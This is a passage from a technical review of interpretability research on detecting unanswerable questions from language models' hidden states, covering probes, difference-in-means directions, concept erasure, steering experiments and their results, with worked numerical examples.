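A coin flip would score an F1 of about 50, 58 and 45 on the three datasets, so the first layer provides almost no useful information. The last layer provides a great deal of it on SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. On Natural Questions, the probes score only four to six points higher than flagging every question would, so F1 is less informative about them there.

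The probe is unlikely to be detecting only that the model is about to abstain, even though it reads the last layer, which also determines the next token. On MuSiQue with the ordinary prompt, Flan-T5-xxl almost never abstained, and its replies had an F1 of 8.2 for detecting unanswerable questions, while the probe scored 77.5. Adding a hint that the question might have no answer greatly improved the replies but changed the probe's score by 1.1 points or less in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was OPT-IML on MuSiQue, where the probe's score rose from 75.5 to 84.9.

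Newer models give similar results. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on six more recent open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, using about 600 questions per dataset. They rescaled each number in the hidden state to a common range, penalized large weights, and chose the strength of the penalty by testing on held-out parts of the training data. When they trained and tested on different questions from the same dataset, the average AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across models. These averages include SelfAware, where the wording of the questions is almost enough to predict the labels.

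### Unanswerable questions that the model answered

Slobodkin and colleagues also plotted the hidden states to see where questions lie when the model wrongly answers them. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and kept the top three. PCA doesn't use the labels, so any grouping in the plot comes from the hidden states.

In the plots, answerable questions formed one group, and unanswerable questions on which the model abstained formed another, well apart from the first. Unanswerable questions that the model had answered formed a third group between them, which Slobodkin and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model was uncertain.

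Unanswerable questions that the model wrongly answers could fall between the two groups whether or not the model was uncertain, because the hidden state at this point reflects both the question and the reply the model has begun to write. These questions have no answer, like the others in the unanswerable group, but the model is writing an answer to them, as it does for answerable questions.

Either way, the plots suggest that a detector could catch many of these errors, since the wrongly answered questions lie apart from the answerable ones. Slobodkin and colleagues describe their probe scores as a lower bound, because a model may also encode answerability in ways that no linear classifier can detect.

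### Subtracting one average from another

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025; published at EACL 2026) finds the direction by subtracting the average hidden state of answerable questions from that of unanswerable ones, without training a classifier.

They do this at many places in the model. A chat model receives each request inside a template, and the last few tokens of that template come after the user's question and just before the reply. Their hidden states can therefore reflect the whole passage and question, but contain nothing from a written answer. For layer *ℓ* and template position *p*, with *M* unanswerable and *N* answerable training questions, the candidate direction is

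$$\mathbf{v}_{\ell,p}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{h}^{(j)}_{\ell,p}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{h}^{(i)}_{\ell,p},$$

where *j* runs over the unanswerable questions and *i* over the answerable ones. A model with 32 layers and four such positions would have 128 candidates.

To choose among them, Lavi and colleagues use steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states while the model runs. The prompt tells the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage does not contain the answer. For each of *K* validation questions, they add the candidate to the hidden state at its own layer and position, and record the probability *p*_un that the reply will start with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". The steering score is

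$$\psi_{\text{steer}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_{\text{un}}^{(i)}}{1-p_{\text{un}}^{(i)}}.$$

A question contributes 0 if *p*_un is 0.5, about 2.2 if it is 0.9 and about −2.2 if it is 0.1. Lavi and colleagues keep the candidate with the highest score. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 32 layers, this candidate came from layer 16 and the last template token for all four of their datasets. In Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which has 48 layers, it came from layer 26 or 27, usually at the last token.

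This step favors the candidate that makes the model most likely to abstain. It does not use the validation questions' labels or measure how well a candidate separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Lavi and colleagues also add each candidate at full length during selection, so longer candidates change the hidden state more.

The best direction for steering may not be the best for detection. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best direction for steering differed from the best for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They compared formulas for the direction within a fixed layer, whereas Lavi and colleagues used one formula and varied the layer and position. The result is therefore a reason to check Lavi and colleagues' choice of layer against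 detection scores, but it does not show that the choice was wrong.

### From a direction to a decision

Once Lavi and colleagues have chosen a direction, they scale it to length 1, which gives the unit direction **v̂**. The unanswerability score of a new question with hidden state **h** is

$$\phi_{\text{unans}}=\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}},$$

which measures how far **h** lies along the direction. They flag the question if the score exceeds a threshold chosen on labelled validation questions. Each possible threshold has a true positive rate (TPR), which is another name for recall, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of answerable questions it flags. A perfect threshold would have a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so they take the one that minimizes

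$$\sqrt{(1-\text{TPR})^2+\text{FPR}^2}.$$

Suppose, for example, that each hidden state has only two numbers. Two answerable questions have the states (0, 1) and (2, 1), and two unanswerable questions have the states (4, 4) and (4, 6). The averages are (1, 1) and (4, 5), so the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, because 3² + 4² = 25, and dividing by 5 gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8).

| Hidden state | Label | Score |
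|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | answerable | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| (2, 1) | answerable | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 |
| (4, 4) | unanswerable | 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6 |
| (4, 6) | unanswerable | 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2 |

The answerable questions score 1.4 on average and the unanswerable ones 6.4, so the midpoint is 3.9. A new question with the state (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0, which is above the midpoint, so the detector flags it as unanswerable.

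Lavi and colleagues' rule would allow any threshold from 2.0 to 5.6, not just 3.9, because all of them separate these four questions perfectly. The new question could fall on either side, depending on which threshold they chose. With hundreds of validation questions, the scores of the two classes overlap and the choice of threshold is much narrower.

The score of 5.0 is not a probability, and it means little without the scores of other questions. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) applies the same kind of direction to models that answer questions about images. It subtracts the midpoint from the score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the training scores. That standard deviation is 3.0 here, so the new question is 1.1 / 3.0 = 0.37 standard deviations above the midpoint. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) instead keeps the direction fixed and fits only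 the constant *b* by logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability.

### Results within one dataset

Lavi and colleagues used SQuAD 2.0, the rebuilt versions of Natural Questions and MuSiQue, and RepLiQA, which asks about specially written documents whose contents are not on the web, so a model can't answer from memory. From each dataset, they took 1,200 questions to calculate the candidate directions, 800 to choose the direction and threshold, and 2,000 for testing. Each of these sets had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

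They report macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one with "unanswerable" as the positive class and one with "answerable". On these balanced test sets, labelling every question unanswerable scores 33.3 and flipping a coin scores about 50. These figures are not comparable with the F1 scores of Slobodkin and colleagues, because labelling every question unanswerable scores much higher on their metric.

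| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | Natural Questions | MuSiQue | Mean | Mean for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 83 | 96 | 79 | 77 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 84 | 89 | 81 | 76 | 82.4 | 87.8 |

The last column gives results for a logistic-regression probe trained on the same 2,000 labelled questions that Lavi and colleagues used to build and tune their direction. The probe scored 2.8 points higher than the direction on Llama and 5.4 points higher on Gemma, though its lead mostly disappears on datasets other than the one its training questions came from. It also flagged more of the unanswerable questions, 87.0% versus 83.6% on Llama and 86.4% versus 81.9% on Gemma.

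Adding a second direction barely improved detection. Lavi and colleagues took the two candidates with the highest steering scores from different layers and positions and added their unanswerability scores together. Averaged over all pairings of source and test dataset, F1 rose by 0.6 points, or by 0.2 when they set the threshold separately for each test dataset. This suggests that one direction captures most of what can be found with simple averages in these datasets. But adding the scores weights both directions equally, so the test could miss a second direction that matters only for some questions.

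Some of the errors came from the datasets. Lavi and colleagues read 100 misclassified questions, half from SQuAD 2.0 and half from Natural Questions, and attributed 53 to a failure of the direction. In 26 cases the label seemed wrong. For example, a question about where the ileum is in the body was labeled "unanswerable", although the passage describes the ileum as the last part of the small intestine. In another 12, the passage contained the answer but did not present it as an answer to the question. The rest had grammatical problems or needed the title of the article, which the model had not received.

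Wrong labels were most common among the unanswerable items from Natural Questions, where they explained 11 of the 25 errors. This is probably because some of the replacement paragraphs that Slobodkin and colleagues used to rebuild the dataset also answer the question. The true accuracy on Natural Questions may be higher than the measured one, but Lavi and colleagues did not check the labels of the items counted as correct, and some of those could also be wrong.

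### Why logistic regression gives a different direction

The difference in means and logistic regression use the same labelled hidden states, but they usually produce different directions. The difference in means counts every example in a class equally. Logistic regression fits its weights to predict the labels, so examples near the boundary affect its direction most.

In the extreme case, a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, can separate the two classes perfectly. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains that logistic regression then moves towards the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. In the example, the closest points of opposite classes are (2, 1) and (4, 4), and the widest gap lies along the line between them. Logistic regression would so approach the direction (2, 3), or (0.55, 0.83) at unit length, instead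 of (0.6, 0.8).

The two directions are only three degrees apart here, but they diverge if one answerable question moves from (0, 1) to (−10, 1). The maximum-margin direction does not change, because the moved point is far from the boundary. But the answerable average moves to (−4, 1), and the difference in means becomes (8, 4). The midpoint rule then wrongly flags the answerable question at (2, 1), because the distant example has lowered the midpoint. A threshold chosen on labelled examples could still classify all four questions correctly.

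A third option is the Fisher discriminant, which corrects the difference in means for how widely the examples of each class spread. Sadeghi and Becker connect it to the difference in means with a single formula. If Δ**μ** is the difference in means, Σ is the average covariance matrix within the classes (a table of how much the numbers vary, separately and together) and *I* is the identity matrix, then

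$$\mathbf{w}_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}.$$

As λ grows, the correction disappears and the result approaches the difference in means. If Σ has an inverse, the result approaches the Fisher discriminant as λ nears zero. Hidden states have more dimensions than there are examples, so Σ has no inverse and λ must be positive.

The table gives the angle of each direction above the horizontal, before and after the answerable point moves. In the third row, λ is the average variance within the classes.

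| Direction | Original points | After one point moves |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 53° | 27° |
| Maximum margin | 56° | 56° |
| Intermediate λ | 53° | 54° |
| Fisher discriminant | 53° | 87° |

In the original example, the points spread equally in both dimensions, so the correction has no effect. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* describes the difference in means as this special case of the Fisher discriminant. After the move, answerable questions vary widely in the horizontal dimension, so the Fisher discriminant gives that dimension almost no weight.

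Whether logistic regression or the difference in means is better depends on the purpose. Marks and Tegmark, who studied how models represent true and false statements, consider a case in which the hidden states also encode another feature, such as the topic, along a direction that overlaps with the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other feature. This improves classification on similar data, but the resulting direction is no longer the one along which the model represents truth. The difference in means recovers that direction if the other feature varies independently of truth. The same reasoning could explain why the probe of Lavi and colleagues beats their direction within a dataset, although they did not test this.

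The directions can differ greatly in real models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines whether a model will follow its developer's instructions or conflicting ones from the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, both the difference in means and logistic regression separated the two outcomes, but the average absolute cosine between their directions was only 0.069, which corresponds to an angle of about 86 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions can separate the same examples, so good detection is weak evidence that a direction is the one the model uses.

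The penalty on large weights also affects the direction, so two probes trained on the same hidden states can have different directions just because their penalties differ. When the classes are equal in size, a very strong penalty brings the logistic regression direction close to the difference in means, because every example has about the same influence.

### Measuring distance from answerable questions

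All of these methods need examples of unanswerable questions, but *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (Du, 2026) describes a detector built from answerable questions alone. The idea is that an unanswerable question should produce a hidden state unlike those of similar answerable questions.

For each prompt, the method averages the last-layer hidden states over all the tokens. It then subtracts the average over all the prompts in the experiment, because hidden states otherwise tend to point in much the same direction whatever the text. If **h̃** is the result for a new prompt and **c** is the average result for the answerable prompts, the score is the cosine distance

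$$d=1-\frac{\tilde{\mathbf{h}}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{\|\tilde{\mathbf{h}}\|\,\|\mathbf{c}\|}.$$

The cosine distance between the two vectors is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. A large distance counts as a sign that the question is unanswerable.

Du tested the method on pairs of prompts that differ in one element. In a math pair, the questions are about the next prime after 29 and the next prime after the largest prime. In a factual pair, they are about the currencies of Japan and Atlantis. In a programming pair, they are about what Python returns for `max([3, 1, 4, 1, 5])` and for `max([])`, which raises an error. The table gives AUROC for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

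| Prompts | Pairs | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 50 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Facts | 10 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Code | 30 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

On the math prompts, distance worked better than searching the replies for words such as "undefined" or "cannot" (AUROC 0.63 to 0.73) or measuring disagreement among five repeated answers (0.30 to 0.62). The models often gave the same wrong answer every time, so their replies to unanswerable questions could be more consistent than their replies to answerable ones.

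The factual scores are no better than chance. They look better because each answerable prompt is included in the average it is compared with, making up a tenth of it when there are ten pairs, so it seems closer to that average than a new answerable prompt would. Du allowed for this by shuffling the labels many times and recalculating the average each time. For Llama, about half of the shuffles gave a gap between the classes at least as large as the real one, and the results for the other two models were little better. On the same test, the math gap was clear in all three models, but the code gap was clear only in Qwen.

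Even on math, the method ranks questions better than it classifies them. Du set the threshold halfway between the average distances of the two classes, which requires labelled unanswerable questions after all. With this threshold, F1 was 0.69 to 0.71, compared with 0.67 for flagging every prompt.

It is also unclear what the distance measures. The gap between the classes was largest at layers 2 to 5 and shrank towards the last layer, mainly because the answerable prompts moved away from their own average. By contrast, Lavi and colleagues selected layers near the middle, and *From Knowing to Abstaining* reports the clearest separation in later layers. Du concludes that models register a broken mathematical rule early, but acknowledges that unusual wording could explain some of the effect. Early layers also closely reflect word choice, and phrases such as "the last Fibonacci number" are rare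 in arithmetic questions.

One of the math prompts asks for 17 multiplied by the current number of moons of Jupiter. Astronomers publish a count of the known moons, so the question has an answer, even if a model's information is out of date. In all three models, this prompt was closer to the average answerable factual prompt than to the average answerable math prompt. Its distance from ordinary arithmetic may therefore reflect its subject matter.

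Du argues that the method fails on factual questions because a question about the currency of Atlantis has the same form as one about the currency of Japan, so nothing moves its hidden state away from the others. Du tested only ten pairs, which is too few to rule out a weaker signal, and tried only one measure of distance at the last layer. A probe trained on labelled factual questions might find a difference that this method misses.

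## Whether the model acts on what its hidden states encode

A model can answer a question even when a probe detects from its hidden states that the question is unanswerable. An informal experiment posted on a web forum tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the SelfAware questions. A logistic-regression probe at layer 15 reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on answerable and unanswerable questions) of 97.4%, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

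These figures overstate what the experiment found. The wording of SelfAware questions nearly reveals the label, so much of the probe's accuracy may come from that wording. A small language model decided which replies counted as abstentions, and the experimenters checked 15 of its decisions by hand. By their count, Llama abstained on 27.4% of the answerable questions, slightly more than on the unanswerable ones. Many of the answerable questions are hard trivia, so Llama's abstentions may have depended more on how familiar the facts were than on whether the question was answerable.

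Among the unanswerable questions, those Llama answered also lay slightly further from the answerable ones than those it abstained on. If Llama abstained whenever a question passed some threshold along this direction, the questions it abstained on would lie further away. But the experimenters never changed a hidden state, so they could not test whether the model uses the signal at all.

### How a signal can go unused

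Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and only the first determines whether the next layer makes the model abstain. The second number is 5 for unanswerable questions and 0 for answerable ones. A probe that reads the second number never makes a mistake, but changing that number doesn't affect the reply. Raising the first number makes the model abstain on every question, although that number contains no information about answerability.

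To test for the first situation, researchers erase the information from the hidden states and check whether the replies change. Here, erasing the second number would correctly show that the model does not use it. Steering with the first number would change the replies without showing anything about answerability.

A direction can separate the classes and change the replies without being a signal the model uses. For example, a diagonal direction that combines both numbers could separate the questions because of the second number and control abstention because of the first.

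### Erasing the difference between the classes

Slobodkin and colleagues tested erasure on Flan-UL2 with a method that Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. It changes the hidden states as little as possible while making it impossible for any linear classifier to recover the label. With two classes, this requires giving both the same average. If Δ**μ** is the difference in means, **μ** the average of all the hidden states, and **w** = Σ⁻¹Δ**μ** the Fisher discriminant, then, provided Σ has an inverse, the edited state is

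$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}{\mathbf{w}\cdot\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}}\,\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}.$$

In the earlier example with four questions, this moves every point along (0.6, 0.8) until its score is 3.9. The answerable question at (0, 1) moves to (1.86, 3.48), and both classes now have an average of (2.5, 3). The points still differ, but no straight line can predict the label from those differences better than chance.

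Slobodkin and colleagues calculated the edit from SQuAD 2.0 training questions and applied it to the last layer as the model generated its first token. With ordinary decoding, F1 for detecting unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2; the published scores imply that the model abstained on about a third of the unanswerable questions before the edit and under a fifth after it. With the relaxed beam search, which also accepts an abstention from the lower-ranked replies, F1 fell from 65.4 to 32.7.

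General damage to the model probably does not explain most of the drop in abstention, because the word-overlap score on answerable questions fell only from 94.1 to 91.8. The exact-match score fell further, from 87.1 to 82.0, so the edit did have side effects. Erasing an unrelated direction of similar importance would show how much any edit of this size reduces abstention.

The choice of layer also limits the conclusion. The last layer's hidden state directly determines the next token, so it already reflects whether the model is about to write "unanswerable" or an answer. Erasing the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions at that layer therefore removes some of the difference between those two replies. The test shows that the separation at the last layer affects what this model writes, but not that an earlier signal of answerability produced that separation. The abstentions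 that remain may come from information that a linear edit cannot remove.

### Steering that silences both classes

Lavi and colleagues tested their direction nearer the middle of the model. They multiplied the unit direction by a strength between −2 and 2 and added the result to the hidden state at their selected layer and position. The prompt invited the model to abstain, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini judged whether each reply did so. The table shows the results averaged over their datasets.

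| Steering strength | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Abstention on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |

Adding or subtracting the direction clearly changes the model's behaviour. But at +2, the model abstains almost as often on questions it could answer from the passage as on those it could not.

This result is consistent with two explanations. The direction may represent answerability, so that the push makes every question resemble an unanswerable one, or it may simply make the model write "unanswerable" whatever the question. Asking the steered model which fact is missing from the passage would help distinguish them, because a direction that only triggers a word should not make the model describe answerable questions as incomplete in any consistent way.

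Lavi and colleagues selected the direction for raising the probability of "un", which makes the second explanation more plausible. They ran the steering test on validation questions under the same kind of prompt, so a strong effect at +2 was likely from the start. The drop in abstention at −2 is better evidence, since they had not selected the direction to produce that drop.

The direction also separates answerable from unanswerable questions, so it must do more than trigger a word. But it could both encode answerability and make the model more likely to abstain, like the diagonal direction in the example.

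Steering every question by the same amount is therefore a poor remedy for false answers, since it makes the model more cautious about everything.

### Prompts that break a formal rule

Du and Hu looked for a signal of formal impossibility and asked why models so often fail to act on it. They built 800 matched pairs of math prompts and 800 of Python prompts. The math categories include division by zero and square roots of negative numbers. In one Python category, the impossible prompt asks for an item beyond the end of a list, as in `[1,2,3][10]`. Both prompts in a pair involve the same kind of operation, and prompt length predicts whether a prompt is impossible no better than chance.

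They tested 11 instruction-trained models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Using half the prompts, they applied PCA to the answerable ones and kept the 100 directions along which those prompts varied most. They took this variation to reflect topic, format and phrasing, and removed it from every hidden state. If the columns of *V* are the 100 directions, the remainder is

$$\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{h}-VV^{\top}\mathbf{h}.$$

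The impossibility direction is the average remainder of the impossible prompts minus the average remainder of the answerable prompts. A new prompt's score is the cosine between its remainder and this direction.

The mean AUROC over the 22 combinations of model and dataset was 0.939 (range 0.841 to 0.993), compared with 0.907 without removing the shared variation. Like the Fisher discriminant, removing the shared variation gives less weight to dimensions in which answerable prompts differ widely. This helps a simple difference in means, but it does not show that the signal exists only in what is left. In three of the four combinations where Du and Hu also trained a more flexible linear classifier, that classifier did at least as well on the complete hidden states.

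The averages combine categories with very different AUROCs. In an earlier group of eight models, AUROC was at least 0.999 for square roots of negative numbers, but 0.67 to 0.87 for undefined trigonometric functions and 0.63 to 0.89 for calls to methods that do not exist. The cotangent of −540° and `(1).startswith("1")`, which Du and Hu use to introduce the problem, belong to these lower-scoring categories. A model may answer such prompts partly because its hidden states do not clearly encode that the request is impossible.

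### Comparing impossibility with refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction largely controls these refusals. Du and Hu asked whether the impossibility direction is close to this safety-refusal direction, which they calculated by subtracting the average hidden state of 50 harmless prompts from that of 50 harmful ones.

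The mean cosine between the impossibility and refusal directions was 0.087, or an angle of 85 degrees, with values from 0.020 to 0.130. These cosines are small, but 2 to 13 times what random directions would give. A further test on four combinations of model and dataset used 5 or 10 impossibility directions instead of one, and at least 96% of the refusal direction still lay outside their span.

The two directions are nearly perpendicular only after Du and Hu remove the variation that answerable prompts share. In the complete hidden states, the mean cosine between them was 0.240, and for Gemma-3-4B on code it reached 0.781. Du and Hu attribute most of this overlap to topic and format. But the model's later layers receive the complete hidden state, so the overlap could still affect behaviour. On the math prompts, the safety-refusal direction alone separated answerable from impossible prompts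 with a mean AUROC of 0.834.

A low cosine could also mean only that harmful requests and impossible calculations are different things. To address this, Du and Hu constructed another direction from impossible prompts alone. They took the average hidden state for prompts where the model noted the problem, for example by replying that a value is undefined, and subtracted the average for prompts that the model answered. They call noting the problem invalidity-aware behaviour. Because all the prompts are impossible, the direction describes a difference in how the model replies.

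The direction for invalidity-aware replies had a mean cosine of 0.40 with the impossibility direction over six combinations of model and dataset, ranging from 0.16 to 0.59. Its mean cosine with the safety-refusal direction was 0.08. Each behavioural direction was estimated from about 50 prompts, and noise in an estimated direction usually lowers its cosine with other directions. The true cosine between the impossibility and invalidity-aware directions may therefore be higher than 0.40.

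Du and Hu conclude that the failure is in routing, meaning that the hidden states contain a usable signal but the mechanism for trained refusal does not use it. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that impossibility and safety refusal have largely separate directions. It does not show that the signal fails to reach every mechanism for abstaining. In the four models whose behaviour they measured, 184 of 386 usable replies to impossible prompts noted the problem, although none of the replies used an explicit refusal such as "I cannot answer". Du and Hu acknowledge that directions they did not measure could be responsible for the replies that noted the problem.

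### What moderate steering changes

Du and Hu also steered these four models along the impossibility direction. They added it to answerable prompts, to see whether the model would start treating them as invalid, and subtracted it from impossible prompts on which the model had noted the problem. They used strengths of 5, 10, 20 and 40 times the standard deviation of the prompts' scores along the direction. As a control, they used a random direction of equal length.

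The table gives the largest effect at any strength, in percentage points above the random control. "Adding" refers to answerable prompts that the model began to call invalid, and "subtracting" to impossible prompts that it began to answer.

| Model | Math, adding | Math, subtracting | Code, adding | Code, subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
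| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

Mistral-7B gives the most consistent evidence. Its effect on answerable code prompts was 2 points at the two lower strengths, then 12.5 and 35 at the two higher ones, while the random direction changed almost nothing. The other models respond less evenly, and choosing the best of four strengths after seeing the results makes all the effects look somewhat larger. Some groups are also small. Gemma's 40-point effect on code, for instance, is a net change in 6 of 15 prompts.

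Strong steering often reduced the models' output to repetition or nonsense. At the highest strength, this happened in 92% of Mistral-7B's replies to answerable math prompts, with both the real direction and a random one. In a later analysis, Du and Hu suggest that steering succeeds when a push large enough to change a model's answer does not break its output. How well the direction detected impossibility did not predict how well it controlled the replies. Mistral-7B had the lowest math AUROC of the four steered models (0.909), but it was the only one whose replies to math prompts changed by at least 30 points both ways.

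An earlier version of the experiment compares refusals of impossible and answerable prompts at different steering strengths. At the lowest strength above zero, steering Mistral-7B on math raised refusals of impossible prompts by 25 points and of answerable prompts by only 2. At double that strength, the increases were 45 and 29 points. For an older Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the largest effect was a 100-point increase for both kinds of prompt. Weak steering can therefore raise refusals mainly on impossible prompts, while strong steering can make a model refuse everything. This does not settle what the direction represents, because impossible prompts may start closer to the point at which the model abstains.

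These earlier figures are based on refusals identified by keywords. For the main results, Du and Hu used language models to help label the replies according to written rules. The first author reviewed uncertain cases, but not every reply. Among Mistral-7B's code replies, 10 of 37 apparent successes failed a second check. Qwen3-8B had no such check. A typical mistake was counting a reply as a success when it gave a normal result and then added an irrelevant remark about an error.

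With better labels than the keyword method gave, 17 of the 24 effects became smaller, and the large effects on math and code fell from 42–100 points to 33–52 points. The random control makes it unlikely that labelling mistakes alone produced the remaining effects. Their exact sizes are less certain than the finding that steering can change replies in both directions.

### Before and after instruction training

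Du and Hu tested whether instruction training creates the separation between impossibility and refusal by comparing six instruction-trained models with base models, which have learned to continue text but have not had that training. On the math prompts, the impossibility direction already worked in the base models, with a mean AUROC of 0.977.

The angle with the safety-refusal direction was also similar before instruction training. Its cosine was on average only 0.037 higher afterwards, and the largest increase was 0.110, in Qwen3-8B. The cosine changed by about 0.0001 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama pair, the only pair that the developer confirmed to share the same pretraining. That comparison is weaker, however, because the base Llama seldom refuses harmful requests, so Du and Hu could not confirm that its "refusal" direction controls refusal.

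The results suggest that training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to connect refusal to formal impossibility. The results do not cover invalidity-aware replies, because Du and Hu could not construct the behavioural direction for base models. Instruction training may have strengthened or weakened that connection without changing the angle they measured.

### Passages and false premises

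Du and Hu treat missing evidence and false premises as limits on their conclusion. For missing evidence, they used 800 pairs of SQuAD 2.0 questions, with each pair sharing a passage. Adding the direction made models treat answerable questions as unanswerable 4 to 24 points more often than the random control. They could not measure the opposite effect because the four models had abstained cleanly on only 0, 1, 2 and 4 of the unanswerable questions to begin with.

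A broader test on 16 models, with simpler automatic scoring, also found the weakest effect on the SQuAD questions. At the best strength, steering reduced false answers by an average of 13 percentage points on impossible math prompts, 9 on code prompts and 0.4 on the SQuAD questions. A direction that helps a model reject division by zero may therefore barely help it decline to answer when a passage lacks the needed fact.

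Du and Hu also used FalseQA, a dataset of questions with false premises. In the earlier group of eight models, the direction from the math prompts detected these questions with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.90, so detection partly transferred. They did not test whether steering along this direction changes how the models respond to FalseQA questions.

### A component shared by different reasons to abstain

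In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) found more overlap between kinds of abstention. They studied ambiguous questions, questions about invented entities, and harmful requests, mainly in Qwen3-4B. For each kind, they calculated a difference in means from 64 pairs of prompts that share a template. In one pair, the prompts ask when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year that identifies the version. Another pair replaces *Pride and Prejudice* with a nonexistent novel.

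Adding any of these directions in the middle layers made the model abstain on more of the answerable prompts. Subtracting one made the model abstain less on prompts where abstaining was right. A direction calculated for one reason to abstain also changed abstention for the others. Itai and colleagues conclude that the directions share a component, and their cosine similarities support this.

This result may not contradict the near-right angle that Du and Hu report, because the two studies measured different things. None of the three kinds that Itai and colleagues tested is a formal impossibility, and unlike Du and Hu, they did not remove the variation that answerable prompts share. The common component they found could lie partly in that variation. It could also be a general tendency to abstain, which different reasons can trigger. Steering along it would then change replies for all three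 reasons, even if the model represents those reasons differently.

The prompts used to calculate a direction also affect whether it controls behaviour. Itai and colleagues repeated their experiment with directions calculated from separate collections of prompts instead of matched pairs, and the effects were consistently smaller. Those directions probably also reflected differences in topic and style between the collections. A weak steering effect can therefore result from a badly estimated direction, even when the model uses the underlying signal.

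### Models that reason before answering

When a model reasons before it answers, a signal in its hidden states has more time to influence the reply. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the SUM math problems. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models still abstained on only 16.9% to 54.2% of the unanswerable problems.

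R1-Distill-Llama-8B's most common failure was to keep reasoning until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens, which happened on 55.3% of the unanswerable problems. It invented an answer to 27.8%. One problem, for example, uses an operation ⊗ without defining it. The model's output repeatedly includes statements that information may be missing, followed by more guesses about what the operation might be.

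Liu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the reasoning had run to the limit, the model correctly abstained at one of these points. They also asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and it often gave the right reason. This test is weaker evidence that a signal was already present, because the model could learn from the request that the problem has no answer.

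Liu and colleagues then trained linear probes on hidden activations from the reasoning, averaging the predictions over all the tokens so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning continued and exceeded 0.8 by the end for most models. They then ran the probe after each segment of reasoning. When the predicted probability that the problem was unanswerable passed a threshold, they inserted an instruction to stop if any step depended on missing information, and let the model end its reasoning early.

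| Model | Abstention on unanswerable problems | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

Abstention rose sharply, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points. The intervention applies only when the probe detects that a question is likely to be unanswerable, unlike steering every question by the same amount. Both the instruction and the early stop contributed. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, abstention reached 43.3% with the instruction alone and 26.1% with the early stop alone.

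The intervention shows that the signal is useful even when the model fails to act on it. It does not show that the model normally uses the signal, because an external probe reads it and a written instruction changes the reply. When Liu and colleagues instead inserted the instruction whenever an interrupted R1-Distill-Qwen-7B replied "I don't know", abstention reached only 41.6%, compared with 73.9% with the probe. Inserting the instruction into every problem would show how much of the remaining gain comes from the instruction itself and how much from choosing when to insert it.

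## Whether a probe reads answerability or features of the dataset

A probe learns whatever difference between its two classes best predicts the labels, and that difference may not be answerability. In SelfAware, the unanswerable questions include whether people invented mathematics or discovered it, while the answerable ones are often trivia. A probe could score almost perfectly by recognizing philosophical questions. It would then flag an answerable question about what Plato thought of mathematics and miss an unanswerable trivia question about a country that doesn't exist.

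### Predicting the label from the words

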